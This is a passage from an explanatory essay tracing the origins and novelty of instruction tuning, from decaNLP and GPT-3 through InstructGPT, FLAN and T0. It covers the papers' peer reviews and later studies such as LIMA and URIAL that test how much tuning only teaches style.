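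T0 has the clearest starting date. Its preprint appeared 170 days after the BigScience workshop opened on 28 April 2021 and 149 days after PromptSource's code repository was created on 19 May, although the organisers had some of the plans before the workshop opened. The repository is 107 days older than the FLAN preprint, so BigScience had started on the tool for writing T0's prompts well before FLAN was public. This supports the T0 team's description of FLAN as concurrent work.

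For Natural Instructions, the researchers' own estimates of up to 6 hours to prepare a task and up to 24 to extract its examples give some idea. At those upper limits, the 61 tasks would have needed

61 × (6 + 24) = 1,830 hours

A team of four working full-time could have done that in 11 to 12 weeks. Most tasks must have taken less time, but the estimate leaves out planning, training the models and writing the paper. The project probably took a few months.

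The range for FLAN is much wider. Wei and colleagues presented it as a remedy for GPT-3's weak zero-shot results, so they probably began after GPT-3 came out in May 2020, at most about 15 months before their preprint. At the other extreme, each tuning run took about 60 hours, and the comparison with GPT-3 covered seven clusters with a separate model for each. Running these one after another would have taken

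7 × 60 = 420 hours, or 17.5 days

Including the template writing and the ablations, the project very likely took at least about a month, even if the team ran several jobs at once.

InstructGPT's starting date depends on which work is included. If labelers were writing prompts by about September 2020, as references to news in some of the prompts suggest, OpenAI went from collecting prompts to deploying a model in about four months, and the full paper followed about a year later. But Leike told AIwire that OpenAI had been developing the underlying techniques "for several years", and in its announcement, the company traced them to a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. If that earlier work is included, the research behind InstructGPT began before decaNLP.

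## What was new at each step, and how reviewers saw it

OpenAI had an instruction-following model in use before Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0 appeared. But each of these systems combined several components, most of which already existed separately. The table compares six systems, in order of first use or first paper. "First" means first among the six.

| Component | decaNLP (2018) | GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI's instruction models (from January 2021) | Natural Instructions (April 2021) | FLAN (September 2021) | T0 (October 2021) |
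|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks written as text | First | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One model trained on many labelled tasks | First | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Readable instructions | First, as questions | Only in prompts | Yes | Yes, in most detail | Yes | Yes |
| Test on a kind of task left out of tuning | No | No tuning | No, only on new customers | First | Yes | Yes |
| More than 100 billion parameters | No | First | Yes | No | Yes | No |
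| Several wordings for the same task | No | No | Probably first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real users' requests in training | No | No | First | No | No | No |
| Demonstrations written for open requests | No | No | First | No | No | No |

Some of these marks are debatable. Zhong and colleagues also held out whole groups of datasets in April 2021, though only for classification, so Natural Instructions shares credit for doing this first. OpenAI's mark for varied wording is an inference. Its labelers wrote their own prompts, so two people asking for a summary would rarely have used the same words. OpenAI could train on customers' instructions only after the January 2021 release.

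### Ideas, combinations and scale

decaNLP has three of the eight firsts, partly because it is the oldest system in the table. Researchers had trained networks on several tasks at once long before 2018. McCann and colleagues' hope that task descriptions would let a network do new tasks is the nearest thing to a new idea in the academic line of work, although they never tested it directly.

GPT-3 was mainly a step in scale. Radford and colleagues had already given GPT-2 tasks as text and let it continue the text, and GPT-3 did the same with more than 100 times as many parameters.

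The papers of April 2021 combined existing ideas in new ways. The previous November, Weller and colleagues had described tasks that were all questions about short passages. Mishra and colleagues covered more kinds of task and took their instructions from crowd work, while Zhong and colleagues combined many classification datasets with plain questions.

FLAN applied a similar combination to a much larger model. Bosma and Wei said that, to their knowledge, they were the first to apply instruction tuning at scale. That is fair for published work, although OpenAI's customers had been using a model of similar size for months.

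FLAN's results suggest that it was more than a larger version of the April papers. Tuning made its models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only the two largest. A team that had run the same experiment on the small models alone would have reported a failure. Experts' earlier expectations give mixed evidence on whether the result was obvious. Khashabi and colleagues had avoided a wide mixture of tasks because they thought it would do worse. Weller and colleagues had written that doing the GLUE tasks well from descriptions alone was far beyond the models of 2020, and within ten months FLAN was doing fairly well on some of them. But Zhong and colleagues had predicted in April that larger models would gain more.

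T0 also combined existing components, using prompts from many writers and a base model less than a tenth the size of FLAN's. In their conference abstract, Sanh and colleagues described the system for converting datasets into prompts first and the model second, and they released both. Without adding a component, T0 also showed that tuning could improve a 3-billion-parameter model, whereas FLAN's small models had not gained from it.

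The supervised stage of InstructGPT used the same training objective as the others. Paid workers had already written answers for SNLI in 2015 and ZEST in 2020, but they filled in examples for a task that researchers had defined, while OpenAI's labelers wrote replies to almost any request. OpenAI then used the resulting model to collect more requests from customers. This seems the most original part of the supervised stage, and it was hard for anyone else to copy, since universities have no customers to collect requests from.

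### Four reviews of GPT-3

Before a conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it, usually anonymously. NeurIPS published the four reviews of the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues, and the reviewers disagreed about how novel the work was.

The first reviewer wanted to "fight for this paper" and recommended it for the best paper award. This reviewer called it "definitely novel and in my opinion unforeseen" that a very large model could do a language task without fine-tuning. The second reviewer called the approach "not novel" because GPT-2 had used the same mechanism, but praised the much wider evaluation and the large gains from increasing model size.

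The fourth reviewer, the most critical, found the better few-shot results "not that surprising" given the extra data, parameters and computing, and thought it unfair to compare GPT-3 with much smaller models. The reviewer also complained of a lack of scientific insight and asked what the paper offered beyond empirical observations, but still judged it worth accepting for its engineering and its findings.

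The third reviewer didn't discuss novelty directly, but thought that either large models reason surprisingly well after just "crunching data", or they don't and researchers need better tests. The reviewer also warned that only a few large industry laboratories could reproduce the work.

The first two reviewers don't really contradict each other, because one was describing a result that few people had expected and the other was describing a method that already existed. FLAN also used a mostly familiar method to get a new result, in its case at 137 billion parameters.

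The first reviewer also considered whether Brown and colleagues should have fine-tuned GPT-3. The reviewer concluded that fine-tuning results would only distract from the paper's real novelty, and that GPT-3 might be at a disadvantage when fine-tuned because it processes text in one direction only. Wei and colleagues later built their paper on fine-tuning a model of that kind. The reviewer's concern about one-directional models held up fairly well. When BigScience compared base models in 2022, the best ones after instruction tuning could use the words on both sides of each input token.

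The fourth reviewer's complaint about size applies less to FLAN and T0, because Wei and colleagues compared FLAN with its own base model, and T0 had about one-sixteenth as many parameters as GPT-3.

### FLAN and T0 at ICLR

ICLR 2022 accepted both FLAN and T0. FLAN, by Wei and colleagues, was an oral, which gives the researchers a full talk, and T0 was a spotlight, the next level down. ICLR (2022) counted 3,391 submissions and 1,095 acceptances, including 55 orals (1.6% of submissions) and 175 spotlights (5.2%).

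FLAN's four reviewers each gave it 8 out of 10, close to the average of 7.80 that Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* lists for orals. The lowest average for any oral was 5.00, and the conference rejected a paper that averaged 7.50, so scores alone did not decide the outcome. Of the more than 80 submissions that averaged exactly 8, most became spotlights, about a third became orals, and a handful became ordinary posters.

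These decisions are good evidence that the reviewers and organisers thought highly of both papers, but weak evidence about novelty. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2022 Venue Overview*, reviewers gave separate ratings for technical novelty, empirical novelty and the paper overall. A reviewer could therefore give a paper an 8 overall while rating its method as familiar and its findings as new. ICLR also told reviewers not to reject a paper just because they didn't find it interesting.

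FLAN's oral and T0's spotlight don't show that FLAN was more original. Each paper had its own reviewers, at least three, and a conference can choose a paper for a talk for other reasons, such as broad interest or a clear result. Acceptance also doesn't establish which work came first, because reviewers judge only submitted papers, and OpenAI had not submitted a description of the model its customers were using.

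Peer review may have changed the FLAN paper as well. ICLR let researchers revise their papers during discussion with reviewers, and the experiment that replaced instructions with dataset names first appeared in December 2021, between the submission deadline and the decision. A reviewer may have asked for it, but Wei and colleagues had another reason to run it, because Webson and Pavlick had questioned that September whether models understand their prompts.

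### Two readers outside the conference

Rohin Shah discussed FLAN in the Alignment Newsletter, right after the paper by Zhong and colleagues. He wrote that Wei and colleagues applied that paper's approach to a much larger model and made several additions: FLAN follows instructions instead of only answering questions, its training includes tasks that require writing, and some of its templates reverse a classification task.

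Schaeffer (2022) wrote that "the idea is simple" in notes on a talk Jason Wei gave to a Stanford reading group that January. Wei and colleagues also called their method simple in their abstract. A simple method can still be novel, though, because it can go untried for years if people expect it to fail or lack the resources to test it.

Shah also highlighted Zhong and colleagues' evidence that tuning mostly brings out what a base model has already learned. Several later papers tested this idea more directly, and their results help show which of the eight components matter most.

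### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a small number of good examples should be enough to tune a model.

LIMA fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, where people write long, helpful answers. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. People then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models.

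| Compared with | LIMA's answer was as good or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Bard, Google's chatbot at the time | 58% |
| text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning | 65% |

The percentages include ties, so they make LIMA look a little closer to GPT-4 than it was. Even so, LIMA did well against text-davinci-003 after training on less than a tenth as many examples as the supervised stage of InstructGPT used.

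Zhou and colleagues also tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. The model scored 3.83 when tuned on filtered Stack Exchange answers and 3.33 with unfiltered ones, so quality mattered. It scored 3.49 with wikiHow articles, which are also well written but nearly all answer a "how to" question. Adding many more Stack Exchange examples made little difference.

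This agrees with OpenAI's second explanation for InstructGPT's advantage, that its prompts were more varied than academic data. It seems to conflict with FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions, where adding tasks kept helping. But those teams measured whether a model gave the correct answer, while Zhou and colleagues measured whether people liked a long reply. A model can learn to write a pleasant reply from a thousand examples and still give the wrong label on an unfamiliar dataset.

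### No tuning at all

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) went further in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer a question, then gave its base model the question and the answer so far, and checked at each position how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. With the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, that token was the base model's first choice about 78% of the time and among its top three about 92% of the time. Many of the exceptions were matters of style, such as a greeting or a "However" before a warning.

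These percentages probably understate the difference between the models. The base model predicted each token from the tuned model's earlier words, and the first few words of an answer can determine the rest. Suppose someone asks whether Maria once had a car. After "Yes, she must have had", both models will continue with "a car". Without those words, the base model might write three more questions about Maria instead. Changing one token in ten can therefore turn a useless output into a useful one.

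Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour without changing any parameters. Their method, URIAL, puts a short general instruction and the same three worked examples before every request. Strong base models with this prompt matched or beat their tuned versions on Lin and colleagues' own set of 1,000 test requests, with GPT-4 as the main judge.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues later tested URIAL on established benchmarks of open-ended requests in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (ICLR 2025). URIAL did worse than instruction tuning, especially with more capable base models, and adding more examples to the prompt did not reliably close the gap. A few solved examples can evidently produce much of the instruction-following behaviour, but not all of it.

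### Answers without instructions

The most direct test of the role of instructions is to remove them. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They took LIMA's data, threw away the prompts and trained a model on the answers alone. With x for the instruction and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer, ordinary instruction tuning adds up terms such as −log p(y₂ | x, y₁). They removed x from every term:

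loss = − [ log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

A model trained only on answers might see "Yes, she must have had a car in order to sell it" without the question. The loss doesn't reward matching answers to questions, yet the model followed new instructions fairly well. It won about 43% of comparisons with a model trained on both prompts and answers, while the untuned Llama 2 won about 2%.

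Log-odds make it possible to compare these numbers, as with OpenAI's preference rates. A win rate of 43% corresponds to −0.28 and one of 2.4% to −3.71, with zero for an even match. Training on answers alone therefore closed

(3.71 − 0.28) / 3.71 ≈ 92%

of the gap between the base model and the instruction-tuned one. This is only a rough estimate, since a model judged the answers and the untuned model lost partly through rambling.

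Hewitt and colleagues explain this by noting that the base model already tends to give a correct answer a higher probability than an answer to some other question. Training on answers makes answers in general more probable, and the base model's existing ranking then favors the right one.

They also found that training on a single narrow task, such as writing poems, made a model follow quite different requests, such as one for a recipe. And they wrote a small set of rules by hand that raised the chance of stopping as the answer got longer, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words. The rules multiply the base model's probabilities:

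p(next token) ∝ p_base(next token) × p_rules(next token)

Suppose the base model has just finished a good answer and gives a 5% probability to stopping there. If the rules make stopping 20 times as likely relative to every other token, the weights become 1.00 for stopping and 0.95 for everything else, so the probability of stopping rises to about 51%. None of the rules depends on the meaning of the request, but the base model combined with the rules won about a quarter of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned model.

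FLAN's results seem to suggest the opposite, because removing the instructions from its training data left it no better overall than the base model. But the two experiments removed different text. FLAN's version without instructions still received the raw inputs, and many of its targets were short labels, so it could learn to guess the task from the form of the input, which doesn't help with a new task. Hewitt and colleagues trained only on full answers, which have much the same form whatever the question. They also measured preferences rather than accuracy.

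Readable instructions may matter most when the same input could belong to several tasks or when the answer has to use particular labels. The wording of an everyday request usually makes clear what the user wants, so the base model mainly has to learn to reply.

### Where a few examples are not enough

Other papers dispute the broader claim that tuning teaches only style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and scored them on tasks with right answers. Performance improved with the number of examples roughly along a power law, so each doubling of the data cut the remaining error by a similar proportion. On mathematics, a handful of examples taught the models the format of a solution, but accuracy kept rising with many more examples.

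Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the superficial part of alignment in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They isolated the changes that affect only how a model makes its final choice of token, added them to the base model, and compared the result with the fully tuned model. These changes accounted for much of the improvement in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but less of the improvement on tasks that need reasoning or a close reading of the context.

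*LIMO* (2025) offers some support for the original hypothesis in mathematics. Its team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 817 carefully chosen problems with worked solutions, and reported 57.1% on AIME, a difficult school competition, and 94.8% on MATH, a broader set of problems. They argued that a few examples are enough when the model already has the knowledge. But the Qwen model had already been through instruction tuning and a great deal of training on mathematics, so the result can't show that a plain base model would need so few examples.

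All these experiments used base models from 2023 or later, which were trained on far more text than GPT-3, so their results may not carry over to the models of 2021. The small BART in Natural Instructions, for instance, could hardly have produced good answers from three examples in a prompt. For strong base models, though, the evidence suggests that training on good answers to varied requests works better than training on large numbers of academic tasks or templates, at least when people judge the replies. OpenAI's labelers were writing such answers before the academic papers of 2021 came out. The academic mixtures have still done better on questions with fixed answers, and their held-out tasks let researchers check whether a model could do something its training had not covered.
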